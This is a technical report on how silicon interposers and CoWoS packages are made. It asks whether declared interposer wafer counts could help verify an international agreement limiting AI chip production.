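# Silicon interposer production as an indicator of AI accelerator packaging capacity

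## Accelerator packages and the idea of counting interposers

A silicon interposer is a thin piece of silicon that carries wiring but no transistors. In many AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, an interposer lies under the processor and memory and connects them. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, has made packages with interposers since 2012 under the name CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Demand grew after generative AI took off in late 2022, according to TSMC's description of the technology, *CoWoS®*. In July 2023, *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) called CoWoS capacity the main limit on the supply of accelerators. In October 2026, the broadcaster CNA still described advanced packaging as a major constraint on production.

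Some researchers who want governments to agree on limits to AI development have looked for physical things that inspectors could count, and the interposer is one candidate. If every accelerator contained an interposer and only a handful of plants made them, each plant could report how many interposer wafers it processed, and inspectors could check the reports. Governments could then estimate how many accelerators the industry was able to build.

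### The parts of an accelerator package

Packaging is the stage of chipmaking that turns a bare piece of silicon, called a die, into a component that fits on a circuit board. For decades it did little more than protect the die and give it electrical contacts, according to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*. An accelerator package holds several dies close enough together to work as one processor.

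Nvidia's A100 accelerator has a fairly simple layout, which Patel and colleagues show in a published cross-section. The processor die, whose transistors do the arithmetic, sits at the top beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies. Tiny copper pillars tipped with solder attach the processor and the memory to the interposer, and layers of copper wiring on the interposer's upper face carry data between them. Copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias or TSVs, carry power and outside signals. Larger solder bumps join the underside of the interposer to an organic substrate, a small laminated board of resin and copper, and the substrate connects to the main circuit board. Later packages hold more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, which has two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20%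 CoWoS price increase*.

The memory is connected through an interposer, rather than soldered straight to the substrate, because it needs so many wires. TSMC lists among its 2019 products a graphics processor with four HBM stacks and a memory bandwidth of one terabyte a second, which is 250 gigabytes, or two trillion bits, a second for each stack. If one wire carries two billion bits a second, each stack needs a thousand wires, and they all have to leave along one side of the stack, where there is only about a centimetre of room.

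TSMC reports that the copper lines on its polymer interposer, a cheaper relative of the silicon one, are 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart, so 250 fit into a millimetre. It alternates signal lines with grounded ones to reduce interference, which halves the number that carry signals. A thousand signals therefore take up 8 millimetres in a single layer, which is most of the side of the memory stack. Silicon wiring has lines narrower than one micrometre and similarly narrow gaps, so it fits at least twice as many. An ordinary organic substrate has much coarser lines than the polymer interposer, so the same thousand signals would need either a longer edge than the stack has or many more layers.

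A full interposer has to be large because it lies under everything else in the package. TSMC's biggest measure about 2,700 square millimetres, 3.3 times the area that a lithography scanner can print in one exposure. For larger sizes, the company steers customers to other versions of CoWoS, including CoWoS-L, which puts small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies meet.

### From blank wafer to tested accelerator

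The companies that design accelerators mostly leave the manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators. Google works with Broadcom, and Amazon with Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to the research institute's estimates of chip production.

Foundries make dies on silicon discs called wafers, which they cut up at the end of production. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and foundries usually give their capacity in wafers a month. Tom's Hardware, citing the market researcher TrendForce, reported industry estimates that put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. These are unaudited analyst figures for what the lines could process if they were full. A declaration of wafer starts would cover the number of wafers that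 actually entered production.

The work runs through six stages.

1. **Advanced logic.** TSMC makes the processor dies for nearly all accelerators, on its newest or nearly newest processes. Phone chips come off some of the same lines.

2. **HBM.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory stacks separately from the processor. HBM now accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

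3. **The interposer.** A foundry etches the holes, fills them with copper and builds up the wiring. Without transistors to make, it can do this on a mature node, meaning an older process, roughly 28 to 130 nanometres, that many foundries can run. TSMC makes interposers for its own packages. UMC and Powerchip, two Taiwanese foundries that specialise in mature nodes, are moving into the business, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積釋單格羅方德引發關注 聯電、力積電攻矽中介層*, a Taiwanese news report. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will start making them for TSMC in New York state in 2028.

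4. **The chip-on-wafer step.** Machines place processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer while it is still whole. Resin then fills the gaps and encases the dies, and grinding thins the interposer to about a tenth of a millimetre. TSMC dominates this step as well, and it runs ten advanced packaging facilities, TrendForce reported. Packaging contractors such as ASE and Amkor, which assemble and test chips that other companies have made, offer similar services.

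5. **Substrate assembly.** The packager cuts the wafer up and solders each interposer, with its dies already on top, to an organic substrate.

6. **Test.** Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, so even a finished package can wait some time before anyone ships it.

Logic, HBM and interposers come from separate production lines and meet only at the chip-on-wafer step. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Blackwell chips that were unfinished at the end of the third quarter of 2025, which had already used logic wafers but not yet any HBM or CoWoS wafers. An inspector counting logic wafers that quarter would therefore have reported a different number of accelerators from one counting packaging wafers, even if both counted correctly.

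### What a verifier wants to know

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published draft of an agreement between governments to restrict large-scale AI training. It would require any group of accelerators more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be moved into monitored buildings. To enforce such a rule, the verifying body has to know how many accelerators are produced and whether anyone is making more in secret.

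In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking each AI chip from fabrication through the rest of its life over looking for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of them hold AI chips. Improvements in distributed training, which splits one training run across several sites, will let scattered buildings act as one. A missing chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer part. New cutting-edge chips, however, come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

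Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can identify a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling plant is unusually large for the building. A facility a hundredth of that size fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

Koopmanschap and Barten then use production totals to estimate the most chips that could be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be much bigger than that. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 20.2 million figure, which comes from outside analysts. An audited production count, taken at the factory, would give the subtraction a firmer starting point,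 but only for accelerators made after the audits began. The millions already built would still need tracing one owner at a time.

### Declared plants and undeclared production

Counting output at a plant that its government has reported is a different job from finding an unreported one. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with both, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure the material and compare it with the accounts. To find undeclared sites, they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information, and they investigate places that look suspicious.

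Early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Every such weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, and governments strengthened the system after Iraq. Baker found no known major failure under the strongest version, which gives inspectors much more freedom to look beyond declared sites.

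Baker also describes three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of declared machines, install undeclared machines in a declared plant, or run an entirely undeclared plant. He had chip fabrication in mind, but the same list applies to interposers. An undeclared plant for advanced processors would have to be a huge new construction project, whereas an undeclared interposer plant might be a well-known foundry that officially makes something else. Such conversions are ordinary business, and UMC and Powerchip are both expanding partly by adjusting lines they already have.

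### The proposal and its three conditions

Under the proposal, every foundry that makes silicon interposers would declare its interposer wafer starts, inspectors would audit the declarations, and the verifying body would convert the wafer counts into accelerator counts.

Counting interposers has several advantages. A package with a full interposer contains exactly one, however many processor dies sit on top, whereas a count of processor dies would count each Blackwell package twice. Packaging contractors cannot bypass the foundries, since Patel and colleagues note that ASE and Amkor must get their interposers from a company such as UMC. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that an interposer's layout depends on the number, size and position of the dies above it. A buyer therefore could not quietly move interposers from one product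 to another, and an inspector who saw the design would have a fair idea of what the wafer was for.

A count at the packaging stage also includes a smaller share of other chips than a count at the logic stage. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic capacity. Still, CoWoS is not used only for accelerators. The first CoWoS customer on TSMC's list, in 2012, was Xilinx, which makes reprogrammable chips, and the list also includes networking chips.

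No published scheme appears to propose declarations of interposers specifically. Scher and colleagues come closest. Under their draft, inspectors would monitor the production of HBM and logic chips, followed by testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves exact definitions to an annex that has not been written, so it is unclear whether "packaging" would include the foundry that supplied the interposer. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest continuous monitoring of semiconductor plants in general. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including these two, and found that six would track chip production and three would inspect fabrication plants. None of their categories concerns interposers, but the categories are broad, so a passing mention in one of the proposals could have been left out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite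 TSMC's hold on CoWoS as one reason why tracking production is feasible.

Counting interposers is useful only if the ratio of interposers to accelerators is stable, or at least known. A simple count already fails for CoWoS-L packages, which contain several small bridges and no full interposer. Packages are also getting larger, with TSMC planning one for 2028 with an area of 14 exposures, and each wafer yields fewer large packages than small ones. An inspector therefore learns little from declared wafer starts without knowing the size and type of what is on each wafer.

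The list of interposer makers has to be short and complete. Completeness matters more, because inspectors can visit ten plants almost as well as three, but missing one plant makes the total too low. TSMC's contract with GlobalFoundries and UMC's expansion show that the list is getting longer.

Output also has to be hard to hide, and interposers are weaker than chips on this point. Scher and colleagues argue that chip production is easy to monitor because it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds and on a process that perhaps two or three plants can run. Interposers need neither. The main safeguard for an interposer count is the rest of the supply chain, since anyone with a secret supply would still have to find processor dies, HBM and a chip-on-wafer operator willing to assemble them.

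## How a large silicon interposer is made

Making an interposer takes fewer steps than making a processor, and most of them are routine in an older chip plant. The unusual parts are the deep copper-filled holes and, in large interposers, wiring that the lithography machine has to print in pieces.

### Vias in a blank wafer

Production starts with a blank silicon wafer, 300 millimetres across and about 0.775 millimetres thick. The foundry coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned glass plate called a mask to mark where the TSVs will go. A chemical developer washes away the resist at those spots, and a plasma etches straight down into the silicon.

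*Foundry TSV Enablement For 2.5D/3D Chip Stacking* (Yu, 2012) gives a hole 10 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres deep for UMC's interposers. The hole reaches only about an eighth of the way through the wafer, so each via is a blind hole at this point.

Copper would leak current into bare silicon, and its atoms would diffuse into the wafer. The foundry therefore lines each hole with an insulator, usually silicon oxide or nitride, and then with a thin barrier of titanium or tantalum. It adds a very thin seed layer of copper on top of the barrier, electroplates more copper onto the seed until the hole is full, and polishes the excess off the surface.

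The holes are difficult to fill well because copper expands more than silicon when heated. A filled via can push upwards and damage the wiring above it, an effect called copper pumping. Yu reported that UMC had to adjust its plating to reduce this. The company used its existing chipmaking tools, although holes of this size were new to its plants. A mature-node foundry that wants to make interposers therefore has to develop a process but does not need a new class of machine.

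### Capacitors in deep trenches

Some interposers also contain capacitors. A processor's demand for current can jump within billionths of a second, and the voltage sags if the power supply responds too slowly. A capacitor directly underneath the processor holds a small reserve of charge that steadies the voltage.

TSMC first put its capacitors between the two lowest wiring layers, where they provided up to about 17 nanofarads per square millimetre. *Integrated Deep Trench Capacitor in Si Interposer for CoWoS Heterogeneous Integration* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presented a version built into the silicon itself. TSMC etches narrow trenches and coats their walls with conducting and insulating films. The walls have far more area than the flat surface above them, which raised the density to 340 nanofarads per square millimetre.

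The trenches share the wafer with the TSVs, and WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Digs Trenches In Search Of Higher Performance* explains that the foundry can make either first. If the trenches come first, heat from the via steps can damage the capacitors. If the vias come first, the foundry has to deal with copper that sticks up from the surface.

A later version of the capacitors stores about 1,100 nanofarads per square millimetre, according to *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC. They limit the capacitors to about 300 square millimetres on any one piece of silicon, because a larger area would contain too many defects. That is roughly a ninth of the surface of TSMC's biggest interposer. Not every interposer has these capacitors, and UMC's product page *2.5D/3D IC* lists them as an option.

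### Copper wiring and bump pads

The foundry builds the wiring by the damascene method. It deposits a layer of silicon oxide, etches trenches in the shape of the wires, plates copper over everything and polishes the surface until copper remains only in the trenches. In the dual damascene version, it etches both the trenches and the holes for vertical links to the layer below, then fills them together. It repeats these steps for each wiring layer.

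In 2021, Huang described the interposer in TSMC's fifth-generation CoWoS-S as having five copper layers and lines narrower than a micrometre. Hu and colleagues report that silicon bridges, whose wiring matches that of the full interposer, have lines 0.8 micrometres wide, 0.8 micrometres apart and 2 micrometres thick.

The foundry forms metal pads on the top layer and plates them with the solder-tipped copper pillars that will hold the dies. The pillars are 30 to 60 micrometres apart, centre to centre.

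Lines 0.8 micrometres wide are easy to print by the standards of modern lithography. Chipmakers can use i-line machines, which work with 365-nanometre light from a mercury lamp. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D chip packaging*, CoWoS production lines have long relied on such machines from ASML and Canon. In 2025 ASML began shipping a newer one, the XT:260, which can resolve 400-nanometre features, half the interposer's line width, and processes 270 wafers an hour.

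The trade magazine Bits&Chips reported that ASML had designed the XT:260 mainly for interposers, but ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN XT:260*, also lists image sensors, displays and photonics as uses. Chip plants everywhere use the same kinds of etching, plating and polishing machines. Equipment purchases would therefore be weak evidence that a plant was making interposers.

### The handover to the packaging line

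A wafer fab carries out every step up to the pads. The wafer is thinned only after the packaging line has attached the dies and encased them in resin. Thinning reduces it from about 775 micrometres to about 100, which removes seven-eighths of the silicon as waste and exposes the bottom ends of the vias.

Packagers work in this order because a bare wafer a tenth of a millimetre thick is fragile. Patel and colleagues think the dies and resin on top may support it well enough that the packager does not always need a temporary carrier.

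An interposer wafer is still thick when it leaves the foundry, and its vias are not visible from the back. TSMC does both the foundry work and the packaging, so its wafers do not have to leave the company. Elsewhere, the division of work varies. Yu described thinning and via exposure as a middle stage that either the foundry or the packaging contractor could do, depending on the contract. GlobalFoundries' agreement with TSMC covers interposers but, according to Tom's Hardware, not die attachment, substrate assembly or testing.

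### Why "65-nanometre interposer" is a loose label

Foundries name their processes after transistor generations, but a CoWoS interposer has no transistors. The dies on top do all the switching. The interposer only conducts signals and power between them and stores a little charge, using wires, vias and capacitors. The foundry therefore skips the steps that form transistors, such as implanting impurities in the silicon and building gates.

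The label probably comes from the wiring. Yu's presentation specified a "65nm-generation BEOL" for UMC's interposers. BEOL, or "back end of line", is the stage of chipmaking in which a foundry adds wiring over finished transistors. UMC used the wiring steps of its 65-nanometre process and skipped the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues call the label inaccurate even for the wiring, and the dimensions support them, since a 0.8-micrometre line is 800 nanometres wide.

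If a list of plants that could make interposers included only 65-nanometre lines, it would miss a foundry that ran similar wiring on a 90- or 130-nanometre line.

Some interposers contain transistors. UMC, for example, also offers "active interposers", which contain working circuits. A definition limited to passive interposers would cover CoWoS-S as TSMC makes it today, but a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a few transistors.

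### Joining several exposures into one pattern

A scanner, the usual lithography machine in a modern fab, sweeps a slit of light across the mask while a lens projects a shrunken image onto the wafer. The largest image it can print is about 26 by 33 millimetres. TSMC's engineers use 25.52 by 32.52 millimetres, or 830 square millimetres, and call this area one reticle, after another name for the mask.

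To make a larger interposer, the foundry uses mask stitching. It divides the pattern among several masks and exposes them side by side in the same film of photoresist. It develops the film after all the exposures, which gives one continuous pattern.

The simplest case uses two masks. In *Large Area Interposer Lithography*, Flack, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) made a test interposer 44 millimetres square from two halves of 44 by 22 millimetres. They printed alternating rows of top and bottom halves down the wafer, overlapping them slightly so that wires crossing the seam would join.

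With four masks, each prints a quarter of the interposer and the seams cross in the middle. A 43 by 58 millimetre interposer, the size of a test interposer in Hu and colleagues' paper, would divide into quarters of 21.5 by 29 millimetres, which fit comfortably inside TSMC's field. Four masks can cover at most 51 by 65 millimetres, or about 3,320 square millimetres, before subtracting the overlap.

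Where two exposures overlap, the photoresist receives light twice, which would distort the lines. *Multiple-mask multiple-exposure lithography and masks* (Yu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a TSMC patent, proposes narrowing the lines on the masks in the overlap to between 50% and 90% of their normal width, so that the total dose stays about the same. Alternatively, the designer can assign each line in the overlap to only one mask. In some of the patent's designs, the centre, where all four exposures meet, contains no wiring.

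The patent also describes how to check the alignment. One mask prints a small box at the seam, and the neighbouring mask prints a smaller box inside it. If the inner box is off centre, the exposures are misaligned, and engineers can measure by how much. Chipmakers normally put such marks in the strips between dies, where the saw later destroys them, but in this design some lie inside the interposer and remain in the finished product. A patent covers what a company might do, so TSMC's production interposers may differ.

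**Alignment error.** Flack and colleagues deliberately misaligned their exposures to find out how much error the wires could tolerate. The lines were 1.5 to 4 micrometres wide, and the main results were for the narrowest. An overlap of 1 micrometre made the copper bulge at the seam, and a large enough bulge would connect neighbouring wires. A gap of half a micrometre narrowed the copper there, and a large enough gap would break the wire. An overlap of half a micrometre worked best. Shifting one exposure sideways by half a micrometre didn't break the wires but narrowed the spaces between them.

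The researchers suggested keeping the sideways error below 20% of the line width as a starting goal, which would be 0.16 micrometres for TSMC's 0.8-micrometre lines. Tom's Hardware puts the XT:260's overlay, or how accurately it aligns one pattern with another, at 0.035 micrometres, so a current machine should be well within that limit.

The experiment is only a rough guide to TSMC's process. Flack and colleagues plated their wires on the wafer's surface, whereas TSMC inlays them in oxide. The team had checked the wires for breaks and shorts under a microscope but had not yet tested them electrically. Micrographs in a 2021 Chip Scale Review article come closer to TSMC's dimensions, showing a 0.8-micrometre line that continues across a seam with a quarter-micrometre overlap.

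Seams also restrict the design. *MMPack* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for arranging dies on interposers that need four masks. It keeps every component clear of the seams, because misalignment there can distort patterns or break circuits. It also keeps the busiest connections within one quarter of the interposer where possible. A signal between diagonally opposite quarters has to cross two seams, because the design rules let wires pass only between neighbouring quarters.

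Stitching quickly raises the number of masks. Suppose each layer of wires needs one pattern and each set of links between layers needs another, so five layers need nine patterns. If stitching splits each pattern across four masks, the wiring needs 36 masks, not counting those for the vias, capacitors and pads.

The scanner also works more slowly. It has to change masks partway through every pattern or take each wafer back for another pass, and align the wafer again each time. Each exposure also prints less area, because a quarter of the 43-by-58-millimetre rectangle fills only three-quarters of the field. 3D InCites (2014) compared two machines printing interposers 35 millimetres square. The one with the smaller field needed twice as many exposures, plus substantial extra time for alignment and stitching.

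### From one reticle to 3.3

TSMC's first CoWoS interposers were about the size of a single exposure. According to WikiChip, the second generation used stitching to reach 1,200 square millimetres and later 1,700. TSMC and Broadcom announced the 1,700-square-millimetre size in 2020, with room for several processor dies and six HBM stacks (Casas, *TSMC Unveils World's Largest CoWoS Interposer*).

The next interposer, which Huang presented in 2021, measured about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles, and could carry 1,200 square millimetres of processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Huang described the method as "2-way" stitching, whereas Hu and colleagues describe four masks. These descriptions are consistent if "2-way" means that seams run in both directions. Hou, Lee and colleagues give the area of the same generation as about 2,600 square millimetres in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers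 to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*. TSMC now quotes a maximum of 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 reticles.

Hu and colleagues write that the company did not continue to four reticles or more because using more than four masks would slow the scanners a great deal, and the error where masks meet was already difficult to control.

They also expected too many faulty interposers, since one defect can ruin the whole piece. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of good interposers is e^(−AD), where A is the area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With an illustrative one fatal defect per 100 square centimetres, about 92% of one-reticle interposers would be good, compared with 78% at 2,500 square millimetres and 72% at four reticles. If the manufacturer discovers a fault only after attaching the dies, it can also lose a processor and several HBM stacks. Hou and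 colleagues therefore want a nearly perfect yield.

Large rectangular interposers fit badly on a round wafer. In a layout by Flack and colleagues, a 300-millimetre wafer holds 21 interposers of 50 by 50 millimetres, which cover about three-quarters of its surface. Hu and colleagues warn that the number per wafer falls steeply once interposers are larger than three reticles.

Hou and colleagues, writing in the same year for the same company, still considered a silicon interposer of four reticles possible, so 3.3 reticles is not necessarily a physical limit. They expected a different bottleneck at five or six reticles. The long side would then reach 75 to 85 millimetres, making an interposer of any material difficult to attach to its substrate.

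The newer XT:260 lithography scanner shrinks the mask image twofold instead of fourfold and prints a field of 52 by 66 millimetres, or 3,432 square millimetres, in one exposure. Canon sells a machine with a slightly larger field. A foundry could use either machine to make TSMC's largest interposer without seams. This would save scanner time and avoid the alignment problem, but the defects and the wasted edge of the wafer would remain.

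The bridges in CoWoS-L have no seams because each is small enough to print in one exposure. Tom's Hardware notes that GlobalFoundries, which will make full interposers for TSMC, has yet to show how well it can stitch large ones.

### Marks of an interposer wafer

Someone could check whether a wafer carried interposers by reading the foundry's records, which list the masks and every process step, or by cutting a sample and examining it under a microscope. The table lists what each method would show and which other products look the same.

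| Mark | On an interposer wafer | Other products that share it |
|---|---|---|
| No transistor steps | Records list no implants or gate layers, and a cross-section shows plain silicon below the wiring | Silicon bridges, stand-alone silicon capacitors and purely passive photonic chips. Active interposers do have transistors |
| TSVs | Copper columns about 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep | HBM dies, some image sensors, some photonic chips, silicon bridges and stacked logic chips, where UMC's vias are 6 by 54 micrometres |
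| Wiring layers | About five layers of copper, with lines near 0.8 micrometres | Silicon bridges, some photonic chips and the upper wiring of ordinary chips |
| Deep trench capacitors | Present in some designs, over a limited area | Stand-alone silicon capacitors. Image sensors can have trenches between pixels, but without the capacitor films |
| Die size | Up to about 2,700 square millimetres, often more than one reticle | Large image sensors |
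| Seams | Overlap strips, and perhaps alignment marks inside the die | Large image sensors, including infrared arrays for aerospace. Interposers from a large-field machine have no seams |
| Mask set | A separate design for each processor, with two or four masks per pattern if the foundry stitches | Every chip has its own masks, and large image sensors may also need several per pattern |

Stitching is older than silicon interposers. Flack and colleagues trace it to the "superchips" of VHSIC, an American programme for very fast chips, and to infrared sensors for aerospace. A plant that has long made large image sensors may therefore already have the stitching skill that GlobalFoundries has yet to demonstrate.

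A single foundry can also make several of the products in the right-hand column. UMC previously supplied interposers for radio-frequency chips, according to TrendForce, and it has licensed a silicon photonics process from the Belgian research centre imec. An auditor at UMC who relied only on the presence of vias or the absence of a transistor stage could easily mistake one product for another.

A die larger than one reticle with TSVs, fine copper wiring and no transistors is almost certainly an interposer, because a large image sensor needs transistors to read out its pixels. It is harder to tell which product the interposer is for. The pads on its surface help, since they have to line up with the dies above, and HBM stacks of one generation share a standard pad layout. But a wafer with HBM pads could still be for something other than an AI accelerator. Intel's Tofino 2, a chip for network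 switches, also combines a processor die with HBM on a CoWoS interposer.

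## Choosing what to count: full interposers, bridges and polymer interposers

When CoWoS entered production in 2012, an interposer was a single slab of silicon under all the dies. TSMC now also sells two other structures under the CoWoS name. CoWoS-L has a moulded interposer, a disc of resin that contains small silicon bridges. CoWoS-R has an interposer made of polymer and copper, with no silicon. Intel and the packaging contractors have their own variants. An agreement requiring companies to declare their "interposer wafers" would have to specify which of these structures count. A definition that covered only single slabs of silicon would leave out the newest accelerators from Nvidia and AMD.

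### How TSMC builds a CoWoS-L package

TSMC developed CoWoS-L because making full silicon interposers much larger than 2,500 square millimetres led to stitching errors, defects and wasted space at the wafer's edge. Hu and colleagues describe the process step by step.

1. In a chip plant, TSMC makes the bridges on 300-millimetre silicon wafers. It forms the TSVs and a first layer of copper, adds more wiring, and finishes each bridge with copper contacts. It tests the bridges and keeps the ones that work.

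2. On a separate wafer, which serves only as a temporary carrier, it builds copper posts. These will carry power and outside signals straight up through the finished interposer.

3. Machines place the bridges on the carrier among the posts, at the spots where two dies will later meet.

4. Moulding compound, a hard resin, fills the gaps between posts and bridges, and polishing makes the surface flat.

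5. TSMC adds a layer of copper wiring that connects the posts and bridges to the dies that will sit above. The result is a moulded interposer wafer.

6. The chip-on-wafer step follows, much as in CoWoS-S. TSMC attaches the processor dies and HBM stacks and encases them in resin. It then adds wiring and solder bumps to the underside, cuts up the disc and joins each piece to a substrate.

Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges on a three-reticle interposer. The resistance of its connections did not change significantly after 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C. They credit the moulding compound with absorbing some of the stress caused by silicon and the substrate expanding at different rates.

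Small bridges need no mask stitching and waste less silicon. At a defect rate that would spoil about 22% of full interposers of 2,500 square millimetres, 99% of bridges of 100 square millimetres would work. TSMC finds faulty bridges before placing them, so only the bridge is lost.

CoWoS-L changes where interposers can be counted, though. In CoWoS-S, a chip plant makes the interposer and sends it to a packaging line, but in CoWoS-L the chip plant makes only the bridges and the packaging line makes the interposer. An auditor can also learn less from bridges than from full interposers. A full interposer has to match the layout of one set of dies, but according to TSMC, one bridge design can go into several products. An auditor with a wafer of bridges might not be able to tell which accelerator they were for, or whether they were for an accelerator at all.

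Hu and colleagues also describe two kinds of bridge wiring. One has the 0.8-micrometre copper lines of a full interposer, and the other has lines 2 micrometres wide in polyimide, a polymer. An inspector who expected every bridge to look like a cut-down silicon interposer would misidentify bridges with the second kind.

### Polymer interposers and bridges in the substrate

CoWoS-R has no bridges either. Its interposer consists entirely of redistribution layers, which are polymer layers with copper lines running through them. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023. The polymer bends slightly, which protects the solder joints underneath and allows larger packages. The drawback is coarser wiring. Chip plants need to supply only the dies on top, so a count of silicon interposers or bridges would not include CoWoS-R packages.

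Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) replaces the interposer with a silicon bridge set into the organic substrate, and the dies sit directly on the substrate. This should cost less than CoWoS at similar yields, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026). A newer version, EMIB-T, adds TSVs to the bridge to shorten the signal path. EMIB capacity cannot be measured by counting interposer wafers or chip-on-wafer steps, because EMIB uses neither.

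The packaging contractors have mostly stayed closer to TSMC's approach. Chip Scale Review (2023) shows CoWoS-L beside a package from ASE's subsidiary SPIL. Both have a silicon bridge in moulding compound, with wiring layers above and below. ASE sells a version called FOCoS-Bridge, and Amkor sells one called S-Connect.

### Which accelerators use which version

According to a September 2026 TrendForce survey, covered by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN in *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*, Nvidia and AMD have moved their accelerators to CoWoS-L, as has Meta with the MTIA 400, which enters mass production in 2026. Microsoft's Maia 200 uses CoWoS-S. TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt CoWoS-L in 2027, and thinks it will remain the main package for AI chips until 2028.

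The makers' statements support most of this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in January 2025 that Blackwell would use "largely CoWoS-L" while the older Hopper stayed on CoWoS-S, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says its advanced packaging technology needs are changing* (2025), so some Blackwell chips may use another version. Huang also said that Nvidia would convert its CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, so an inspector who knew only a plant's total capacity would not know how it was divided between the two.

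AMD says its MI455X accelerator uses CoWoS-L packaging. The previous MI350 series used CoWoS-S, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350*, so TrendForce's statement fits AMD's current generation better than it fits all the AMD accelerators now in use.

There is no such confirmation for Microsoft's Maia 200. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) gives the chip's manufacturing process and its 216 gigabytes of HBM but does not name a version of CoWoS. Six stacks of 36 gigabytes would supply that much memory, and TrendForce puts the capacity of a CoWoS-S package at two processor dies and eight stacks. The CoWoS-S label is plausible, but TrendForce is the only source for it.

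The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC would package 85.8% of them, with 54.6% of the total in CoWoS-L and 31.2% in its other packages. Other companies would package the remaining 14.2%, or about 3.7 million accelerators.

Some AI accelerators will have no interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to put part of its Trainium 3 output on a version of EMIB in the first half of 2027, and Google to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028. TrendForce expects Google to start using EMIB in 2027. UDN's December 2026 report *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積先進製程放量* describes industry expectations of volume production between late 2027 and 2028. The forecasts differ by several months, but none puts large-scale use of EMIB in AI accelerators beyond 2028.

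Accelerators also share these packaging lines with other chips. DIGITIMES lists AMD's Venice server processor among the chips for CoWoS-L and for the bridge packages of ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Nvidia plans to split packaging of its Vera server processor between TSMC and the contractors. Neither processor has HBM in its package, so an inspector can easily tell them from accelerators.

### Larger packages and square panels

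TSMC makes full silicon interposers only up to 3.3 reticles. Its first CoWoS-L product, at 3.5 reticles, entered production in 2024, and its annual report for that year said that development work was shifting from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L. The table combines the size of Hu and colleagues' test package with the plans TSMC presented in April 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The last column is simple division.

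| Interposer size | Status | HBM stacks | Reticles per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reticles | Test package, 2023 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 5.5 reticles | In production, 2026 | 12 | 0.46 |
| 9.5 reticles | Planned for 2027 | 12 | 0.79 |
| 14 reticles | Planned for 2028 | 20 | 0.70 |

TSMC plans to make packages larger than 14 reticles in 2029, with up to 24 HBM stacks. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that its 5.5-reticle packages already have yields above 98%. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reported that the chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeated the plan in round numbers in October 2026, with five reticles in production and nine and fourteen to follow. Intel's packages are growing too, and it claims that EMIB-T will pass 8 reticles in 2026 and 12 by 2028.

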